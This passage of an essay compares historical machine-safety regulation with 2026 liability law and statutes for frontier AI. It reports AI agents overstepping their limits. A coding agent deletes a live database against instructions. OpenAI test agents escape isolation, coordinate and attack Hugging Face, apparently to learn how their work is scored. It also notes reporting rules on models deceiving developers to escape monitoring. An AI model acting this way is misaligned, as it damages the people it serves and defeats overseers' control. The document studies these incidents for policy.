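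Regulators may also require less after a disaster than investigators recommend. In 1969, after a mid-air collision killed 83 people in Indiana, the NTSB recommended collision-avoidance systems for all civil aircraft. In January 2025, another mid-air collision killed 67 people near Washington. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac*, Homendy (2026) said the board had been warning for over five decades about relying on pilots to see and avoid each other.

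Anyone who starts from a law can easily find a disaster that came before it. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recalibrating risk* that some crises produce no significant regulation, perhaps including American mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina, and that some rules arrive without a crisis, such as the 1990 programme against acid rain.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the frequency and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in disaster policy over the following four years. It found almost no relationship. For example, Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths than their long-term average, but Chile's policy score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's barely moved. If anything, countries with more or worse disasters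 than usual improved their policies slightly less, possibly because recovery uses up the money and attention that prevention needs. Galanis (2026) argues that climate disasters, too, can strengthen people's beliefs about the problem while reducing the policy response.

This evidence comes from governments' assessments of their own progress. Floods are also much less directly linked than burst boilers to a machine that somebody could change. Still, the study is a good reason to suspect that famous cases exaggerate how much disasters prompt change. No single disaster prompted four of the nine compulsory features in the table (couplers, factory guards, safer cars and cockpit knobs).

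### What an operator error figure can prove

A Maine resident who wanted the state to stop inspecting cars sent legislators NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018), a summary of the survey behind the 94 percent figure. He argued that inspections wasted money because vehicle faults accounted for so few crashes. Companies developing self-driving cars have used the same figure to argue for replacing the driver.

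The survey is weak evidence for his conclusion in any case. NHTSA says investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly noted faults visible from outside, such as bad tyres. Machines that keep their own records can add another bias. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how bad design causes errors, explains that if a device mishandles a user's correction, its log may record the wrong value as the user's instruction.

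Operators had also been blamed for most accidents for a long time without the law changing. Pittsburgh employers already attributed 95 percent of accidents to workers when Eastman arrived in 1907. Reformers had a better argument when they could show that competent people kept making the same mistake with the same equipment. Pilots of all levels of experience confused the flap and landing gear controls in some aircraft, but not in the C-47. The drivers who crashed one year were almost entirely different from those who crashed the next. Designers can plan for errors this regular, but punishing the people who made them does little to prevent other people from making them later.

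Homendy goes further and says that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". This is a useful rule for investigators because it keeps them looking after they have found the mistake. But it is too strong as a general claim, since the NTSB itself named the engineer's texting as the probable cause of the Chatsworth collision. An error can be a real cause even when it is easier to build a system that tolerates it than to train people not to make it.

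Suppose 100 factory workers together make 1,000 dangerous slips a year, and one slip in 50 injures someone. Training costs $100 per worker each year and halves the number of slips. Machine guards cost $20,000, last ten years and make 90 percent of slips harmless.

| | Slips a year | Injuries a year | Cost a year | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 20 | – | – |
| Training | 500 | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
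| Guards | 1,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $111 |
| Both | 500 | 1 | $12,000 | $632 |

Once the factory has guards, training prevents only one more injury a year, for $10,000. Every injury in this example starts with a slip, so the operator error figure is 100 percent in all four rows and doesn't show that guards would prevent 18 of the 20 injuries.

Training could be the better choice if the numbers were different. If the guards cost more than $18,000 a year, they would cost more per injury prevented than training does. If they got in the way and workers removed half of them, 11 people would be hurt each year, one more than with training alone. The Evans safety guard and the seat-belt interlock both had this weakness.

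The evidence from real workplaces mostly favours guards. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering changes prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Training did little by itself. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, but the finding matches Haddon's case for passive protection. The review also found that laws and enforcement helped, though less than engineering changes did. This makes sense because a law requiring guards prevents injuries only at firms that obey it and would not have installed guards anyway.

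### When insurers had leverage

In theory, an insurer could do much of a safety regulator's job. *Outsourcing Regulation*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering and using information about risk. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can attract customers by requiring it and cutting premiums by more than the precaution costs.

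Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which insurers can influence safety:

- charging more for higher risks
- choosing whom to cover
- setting the terms of the policy
- managing claims
- helping customers prevent losses
- research and education
- working with government regulators

Hartford used most of these on boilers. Fitch warned that insurers trying to save a lot on inspections risked a disproportionate rise in losses. Car insurers had less control over the machine and relied more on research, lobbying and lawsuits.

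Hartford also insured its customers' own property. Most other machines mainly injured people, and while courts excused employers, insurers had little liability to price until workers' compensation laws created it.

The Manchester boiler association feared that insurance would make owners careless. If it does, some of the harm that insurers prevent may be harm that insurance made more likely.

Insurers decisively shaped the content of the American boiler rules but were not decisive in making them compulsory, and British insurers opposed compulsory inspection. Insurers had no obvious influence on six of the nine compulsory features. A mandate therefore does not require pressure from insurers, and such pressure can even delay one if private inspection persuades legislators that they need not act.

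### Fixes, statistics, liability and uniform rules

All nine compulsory features existed in some working form before the law required them, though positive train control needed years of further development. By contrast, the drunk-driver rule is overdue partly because no car on sale has a suitable detector. The lack of a common fix was also one reason the FDA chose process duties for software.

A fix does not have to be finished before a law requires it, because the law can itself encourage invention. The 1852 Act required steam gauges, and Langlois and colleagues note that Americans took out some 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. But a good fix does not guarantee such a law, as the blade brake for table saws shows.

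Public statistics seem to matter most when people die one or two at a time. The laws on couplers, cars and medical devices all followed published counts, which showed that scattered accidents added up to a national problem. Parliament acted without such a count after the single disaster at Armagh. Statistics are not always enough, though, since the table-saw rule failed even though the injuries were well documented.

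The rising cost of liability changed how large firms behaved, as Aldrich argues, but its effect on legislatures was less obvious. Congress required couplers when a railwayman's death cost his employer perhaps $200, and it passed the car safety act two years before *Larsen* made carmakers liable for designs that worsened injuries.

A regulator can enforce a rule more easily when there are few makers, as with aircraft and cars, because it has fewer designs to check. A rule can still be enforced when there are many makers, as with boilers, which inspectors checked at each site. However, a small industry may find it easier to organise against a rule.

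Boiler makers and railways had their own reasons to want uniform rules, which probably made the boiler and railway laws easier to pass. This cannot explain the car safety act, which carmakers at first opposed.

### Public interest or industry interest

Scholars disagree about whom such laws serve. The public-interest reading, which Burke applied to steamboats, is that owners failed to protect people and the government stepped in. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common version of this story, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and elected officials respond with new rules. The main rival is capture theory, associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

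Capture theory explains some of the details well. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and the 1852 Act granted this. The committee that wrote the boiler code included two boiler manufacturers but nobody who tended boilers. The theory best fits the red-flag law of 1865, because railway and coach owners lobbied for it and it slowed a competitor.

Capture theory does worse at explaining why the laws passed. Carmakers and many railways resisted them, and ASME records that some boiler manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure. SawStop stood to profit from a table saw rule more openly than any other company in these cases, and it did not get one. Defenders of the theory could reply that rival toolmakers had more influence, but then the theory would fit either result.

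Public pressure probably had more influence on whether a law passed, and industry had more influence on its terms. Political beliefs also mattered. In the 1830s, Whigs tended to support steamboat regulation and Democrats tended to oppose it as a threat to property rights, but by 1852 it had support from both parties.

### How much fourteen cases can show

This sample is biased towards success, because historians write more about laws that passed than about machines that nobody regulated. Balleisen and colleagues chose crises that had led to new rules in order to study how the change happened. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers looking for lessons for advanced AI had mostly picked their cases by intuition. In its systematic scoring of American federal regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency scored nearly twice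 as high as the next agency, the Federal Reserve, and several other financial regulators also ranked near the top. None of the fourteen cases here involves pollution or banking, and all are American or British.

The delays in the table also depend on the starting date chosen. Congress acted on cars five years after Liberty Mutual's prototype, but 24 years after De Haven's study of falls. A law passed after a long delay may not have caused all the safety gains that followed, since steamboats, railway couplers and cars were already becoming safer.

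A working fix existed before all nine mandates. Even this pattern, the most consistent in the cases, is limited evidence. If only 72 percent of all such laws had a fix ready beforehand, nine laws picked at random would still all have one about 5 percent of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), and these nine were not picked at random.

A workable fix comes closest to being a necessary condition for a mandate, at least for a rule that names a feature or a result. The harm also has to become a political issue, through either a disaster or a long campaign with good statistics. The cockpit knobs may be an exception, since specialists seem to have settled their design among themselves. Ordinary users must then be willing to live with the feature, or the rule may not last. Disasters, insurers and the wish for uniform rules each sped up some mandates, but others were adopted without them.

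The evidence that reform required an available fix is fairly strong. Ranking the other causes is much more speculative, because several were usually present at once. By 1966, Congress was facing rising road deaths and a scandal over private detectives, and it had good research and safer prototypes to draw on. There is no way to know how long carmakers could have resisted regulation without the scandal.

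## Who answers for harm from frontier AI under the law of 2026

When frontier AI causes harm, courts can already make somebody pay. Few laws require the model itself to be safer. Congress has passed none, and the main state laws, in California and New York, mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. The European Union goes further, but still leaves developers to work out most of what a safe model must do.

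### One deletion and four possible culprits

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on a computer, to tidy its files. An employee asks the agent to remove duplicates, but it also deletes six years of a customer's invoices. The customer, a caterer, spends $40,000 reconstructing them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit similarly deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to change nothing.

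The employee is the operator here, but he is unlikely to pay, because employers generally answer for their employees' carelessness at work. The law is harsher on people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, someone who publishes intimate images of another person without their consent, including images made with AI, can go to prison. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duty on the company that built the image generator.

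Nobody can sue the agent itself, which has no money and no legal standing. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

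The caterer's best claim is against the bookkeeping firm, which deployed the agent. The firm had a contract to look after the invoices, and a court could find it negligent for letting the agent delete files permanently or for keeping no backup.

A claim against the developer is harder. In most American states, product liability does not allow recovery from a manufacturer for purely financial loss, and it is unsettled whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The bookkeeping firm could try to recover its own loss from the developer, but developers' standard business terms often cap their liability at about a year's fees.

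Such a cap can make a worthwhile safety feature unprofitable. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent, and each year one in a hundred loses $40,000 this way, or $4 million in total. The developer could make every deletion reversible for 30 days at a cost of $1 million a year. But if its liability to each firm is capped at the $6,000 the firm pays in annual fees, it owes at most $600,000 a year and saves money by leaving the agent as it is. It might still add the feature to please customers, but as with the uncovered gears in the laundry, the party best able to change the machine bears only a small part of the loss.

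### Whether a chatbot is a product

People who suffer physical harm have a better chance of winning a lawsuit against the developer. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, alleging that the app's design was defective, partly because it did not confirm users' ages.

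The company replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to accept this at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but the distinction will often be hard to draw because a chatbot harms people through words. A cruel reply, for example, could be seen as a design defect or as the expression of an idea.

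Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. The same theory could be used to sue a developer whose model runs inside another company's agent. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. That makes it a much weaker precedent than *Larsen*, in which an appeals court recognized carmakers' duty to people in crashes.

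Developers also still blame users. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Under American product liability law, misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a suicidal teenager using ChatGPT.

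States have begun suing too. The Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California followed on 16 November 2026 with a suit over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in during testing, with no outside user involved, so OpenAI was both maker and operator.

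California is suing OpenAI under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, a very old claim for interfering with rights the public shares. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI argues that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every major lab does face the problem, that is a better reason to adopt a general rule than to excuse OpenAI.

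California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would total only $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger sums. The state also wants a court order to end the alleged nuisance. If the judge ordered particular safeguards, OpenAI would have to build them in, but its competitors would not.

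### Europe's new liability rules

Garcia's case left open whether AI is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as one. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires.

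An ordinary claimant could find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a model with billions of parameters. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may use this defence often.

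The directive would not help the caterer, because it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's private photographs, the family could claim against both the maker of the agent and the developer of a defective model inside it, and neither company could exclude this liability by contract.

### What the statutes require

Damages come after the harm and leave the company to decide what to change. The following rules and proposals apply beforehand:

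| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Process duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting | Process duty |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Process duty |
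| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | First due August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 | Include "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | Design standard among process duties |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Remind children "at least every three hours" to take a break | Design standard and process duties |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Design standard and process duties |
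| US House draft | Not passed | Audits twice a year | Process duty |
| US Senate draft | Not passed | Take due care; government could block unsafe models | Negligence and approval |

SB 53 is the most important American law on frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

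These companies must publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous and how they use outside assessors. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. But a company must follow its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about it, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises never to release a model that fails a certain test has therefore set a performance standard for itself. It can later weaken that promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

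The reporting duty covers only very serious events. One kind of "critical safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The caterer's loss is one 25,000th of that sum. Other kinds involve death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would therefore go unreported, although people in aviation learned a great deal from theirs.

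Supporters of SB 53 have a reasonable answer to the complaint that it requires too little. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave the public unprotected. A law that forces companies to disclose evidence helps legislators write better rules later. The Franklin Institute's experiments gave Congress similar evidence about boilers, although Congress then took 16 years to use it well.

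New York's law was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to make further rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote by legislators.

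### The shutdown rule that California rejected

SB 1047 came closest to requiring a safety feature in frontier models themselves. It would have required developers to have a way to shut down a covered model completely, including any copies they controlled, before they began training it. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

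Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then appointed the experts whose report led to SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as taking "a very light-touch approach".

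A shutdown switch would not have helped the caterer, since the agent could delete the invoices before anyone used the switch. It would be more useful against an agent that kept attacking other computers for days. But the bill did not specify how quickly the shutdown had to work, or whether it had to work against a model that resisted it.

Companion chatbots have more specific rules, probably because the danger is easier to describe. SB 243 makes companies tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm before their chatbots can talk to users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Regulators can easily check whether a chatbot gives minors the required reminder every three hours, but a lonely teenager may dismiss it as easily as drivers silenced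 the seat belt buzzer.

### What European regulators can order

The EU AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must protect these models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, but developers still largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

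Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike California's regulators, it can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This makes the European process duty stronger than the American ones, because the Commission can act against a dangerous model even when the developer's paperwork is complete.

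The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, are closer to traditional machine safety law because they require systems that people can oversee and stop. A general-purpose model does not become subject to them just because it is powerful, so an office agent that tidies files would usually fall outside them.

### Washington and the states

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

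Two drafts in Congress would add federal AI rules but restrict state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

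A federal freeze without strong federal rules would leave even less law than there is now. Uniformity has value for developers, as it had for boiler makers, but the boiler makers wanted a single strict code, and neither draft contains a comparable one.

### Uses, models or companies

People who want AI rules disagree about what the rules should cover, and one group would regulate uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, lawmakers should regulate the bomb, because the motor's maker cannot foresee every use. Regulating uses works well for the bookkeeping agent, since the firm knows which files matter and can restrict what the agent may delete. But it also requires thousands of deployers to guard against faults that only the developer can find or fix.

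Regulating models puts the duty on the developer, but lawmakers then need a way to identify the dangerous models. California and the EU both use a threshold of training compute because it is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer after training, and that computing does not count towards the threshold.

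In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. Their rules would cover the largest developers, identified by something like their spending on AI research, and would govern how those companies manage risk as a whole. Some dangers arise before there is a product to regulate, for example if a company fails to secure a model against thieves or loses control of it in testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved experimental models, is one such case. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies the rules would cover.

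The obvious gap is where a small company, or a person with a downloaded model, can do as much damage as a large developer. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The act already combines two of the approaches, setting one threshold for the model and another for the company's revenue.

Regulating companies rather than machines also tends to produce duties about process, because companies work through procedures. Aviation regulators supervise Boeing's organisation and also approve each aircraft design. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach doesn't rule out doing the same for AI once someone can write a good test.

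### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much stronger federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and limits on the pace of progress across the industry.

Several of these are process duties, but the testing rule is not. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or training inside the company, that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public" (essay quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This resembles the approval an airliner needs before it can carry passengers.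 The testing rule would become a performance standard only when somebody defined the tests and the passing score, which Amodei's outline leaves open.

The evaluators Amodei proposes would have roughly the access of an employee but would come from outside the company. That should make them harder to pressure than the Boeing staff who approved much of the 737 MAX, as long as the company cannot choose or dismiss them.

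Unlike any rule for boilers or cars, the speed limit would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would give people time to find faults before a flawed model can affect its successor, but would not ensure that they find them.

Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. He would also keep existing liability, as Congress did for cars in 1966, so complying with the new law would not protect a company from lawsuits. But he wants responsibility "apportioned based on fault", which in the deletion case would mean proving that the developer had been careless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability should stay but doubts that it could ensure safety on its own. A company could not pay the full damages for a large enough catastrophe, so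 the threat of having to pay them would not make it careful enough.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 2 percent for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and half for a startup earning $20 million. So his objection is strong against a rule that covers startups and fairly weak against one that covers only the largest developers. Amodei's outline is about frontier models and the companies that build them. But exempting everyone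 else would leave out small downloadable models, which have long worried safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note. A legislator cannot fully satisfy both Sacks and those advocates with one threshold.

Amodei's motives are open to question even if the threshold is right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written about his first essay in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown could protect a leader's position. But a company seeking only shelter from competition and lawsuits would have little reason to keep state laws and tort liability in place. The details Congress would have to settle, such as who licenses the testers, will probably be better evidence of regulatory capture than the outline is.

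Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said he expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. The White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which the leading developers signed in September 2026.

### Mostly documents and reports

In December 2026, no American statute requires a frontier model to reach a set level of safety before its developer can train or release it. SB 53 requires a framework covering ten topics, a public report with seven basic items and four summaries of risk work, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still release an agent that permanently deletes a customer's files. New York's law will add similar requirements in January.

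The few rules that require specific features mostly concern particular uses, such as reminders in companion chatbots and stop buttons in high-risk AI systems in the EU. For frontier models in general, the EU requires developers to reduce serious risks and can order a model off the market, but it has not specified how safe a model must be. Almost everything else that current law requires of frontier developers before harm occurs is a document, an assessment or a report.

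## Which of the historical triggers are present for frontier AI

Lawmakers required safer boilers, trains and cars after some mixture of shocking accidents, good evidence about operators' mistakes, pressure from insurers, a remedy that worked and companies that wanted uniform rules. As of December 2026, people inside the AI industry are asking for regulation more openly than most makers of those earlier machines did. But AI's accidents have so far been small or hard to see, and nobody can test a model as reliably as an inspector could test a boiler.

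### Accident scale: partly present

The nearest thing to a boiler explosion so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how OpenAI's software would score their work.

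The *Moselle* disaster killed at least 81 people at a city landing, and Congress passed a law within eleven weeks. Nobody has reported any deaths from the break-in, which took place on computers that few people will ever see. The steamboat bill was also already halfway through Congress at the time of the disaster. No AI bill was that far along in July 2026, and almost five months later Congress has still not passed one.

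The *Helen McGregor*, whose explosion in 1830 led to research instead of rules, may be a closer comparison. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions. They took no payment, and they stand by their findings. But OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR also acknowledges that some of its decisions about the text were influenced by worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders. The NTSB, by contrast, does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

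There is a stronger case that chatbots have caused deaths. The parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine blame chatbots for their sons' suicides, and Setzer's mother campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots. Like the campaign for safer cars, hers drew attention to people who had died one at a time, rather than in a single disaster like the *Moselle*. It also led to a few compulsory features, such as reminders to take a break. But those features apply to companion chatbots and do nothing about agents that break into other companies' computers.

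Published counts of AI incidents are rising. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review user-submitted reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has recently averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The monitor counts nearly as many incidents in a month as the database does in a year, so neither total means much without its definition of an incident. Both probably miss many incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a lower bound.

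Companies add little to these records. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016 and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents. In their filings, they had usually warned investors when the relevant risk was that an AI system might fail, but almost never when it was that the system might damage elections or the news.

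The railway statistics of 1889–90 helped the campaign for safer couplers because they counted a particular kind of injury with an obvious remedy. The AI databases combine reports of biased hiring software, faked videos and car crashes, so Congress cannot tell from a rising total what to require.

### Operator error figures: absent

Nobody appears to have published an AI equivalent of the 94 percent figure for drivers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) partly explains why. The main incident databases rely on news articles, which seldom contain enough detail to identify a cause, and the developers who have that detail have little incentive to share it. The databases' labels are also open to dispute. After hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, a label that Allmendinger and colleagues did not rely on.

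Better records are possible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a report form with separate boxes for the user's behaviour, the data, the model, the deployment and gaps in policy. If investigators ticked every box that applied, their results would avoid the main flaw in Heinrich's 88 percent figure, which was that he assigned each accident a single cause.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a published figure for how often makers are to blame. The researchers used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents and match them to tasks such as drafting legal documents. They then looked for cases where the system's character had suited the task badly and so led to the incident. For example, a system might have been imaginative when people who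 knew the task wanted it to be practical. The researchers attributed 74 percent of the badly matched tasks to developers' design choices.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 197 developers, who had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, what they would prefer. If the answer differed from the workers', the study attributed the mismatch to developers in general. It had no category for a careless user. The 74 percent figure therefore depends as much on the study's categories as Heinrich's figure did on his, though it assigns responsibility to developers rather than workers.

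Even without such a figure, the nearest person can end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB called her inattention the probable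 cause, but people are bad at staying alert while watching a machine that usually drives correctly, which was her job.

Elish's idea does not apply to every user. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, so they had real control over the harm.

A person supervising agents may have much less control. Suppose an employee oversees ten agents, and each asks for permission 30 times an hour. That leaves 12 seconds for each request. The employee will probably get used to clicking "approve", much as the Therac-25's operator got used to pressing "P".

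When an agent acts without asking, there may be no operator comparable to a steamboat engineer. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and California sued the company, not whoever started the exercises. If such cases become common, lawmakers might spend less time punishing individuals than they did with steamboats, because there will often be no such person to prosecute. But a company that sells agents could easily create a new operator by making a customer's employee click a button accepting responsibility.

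### Insurers: partly present

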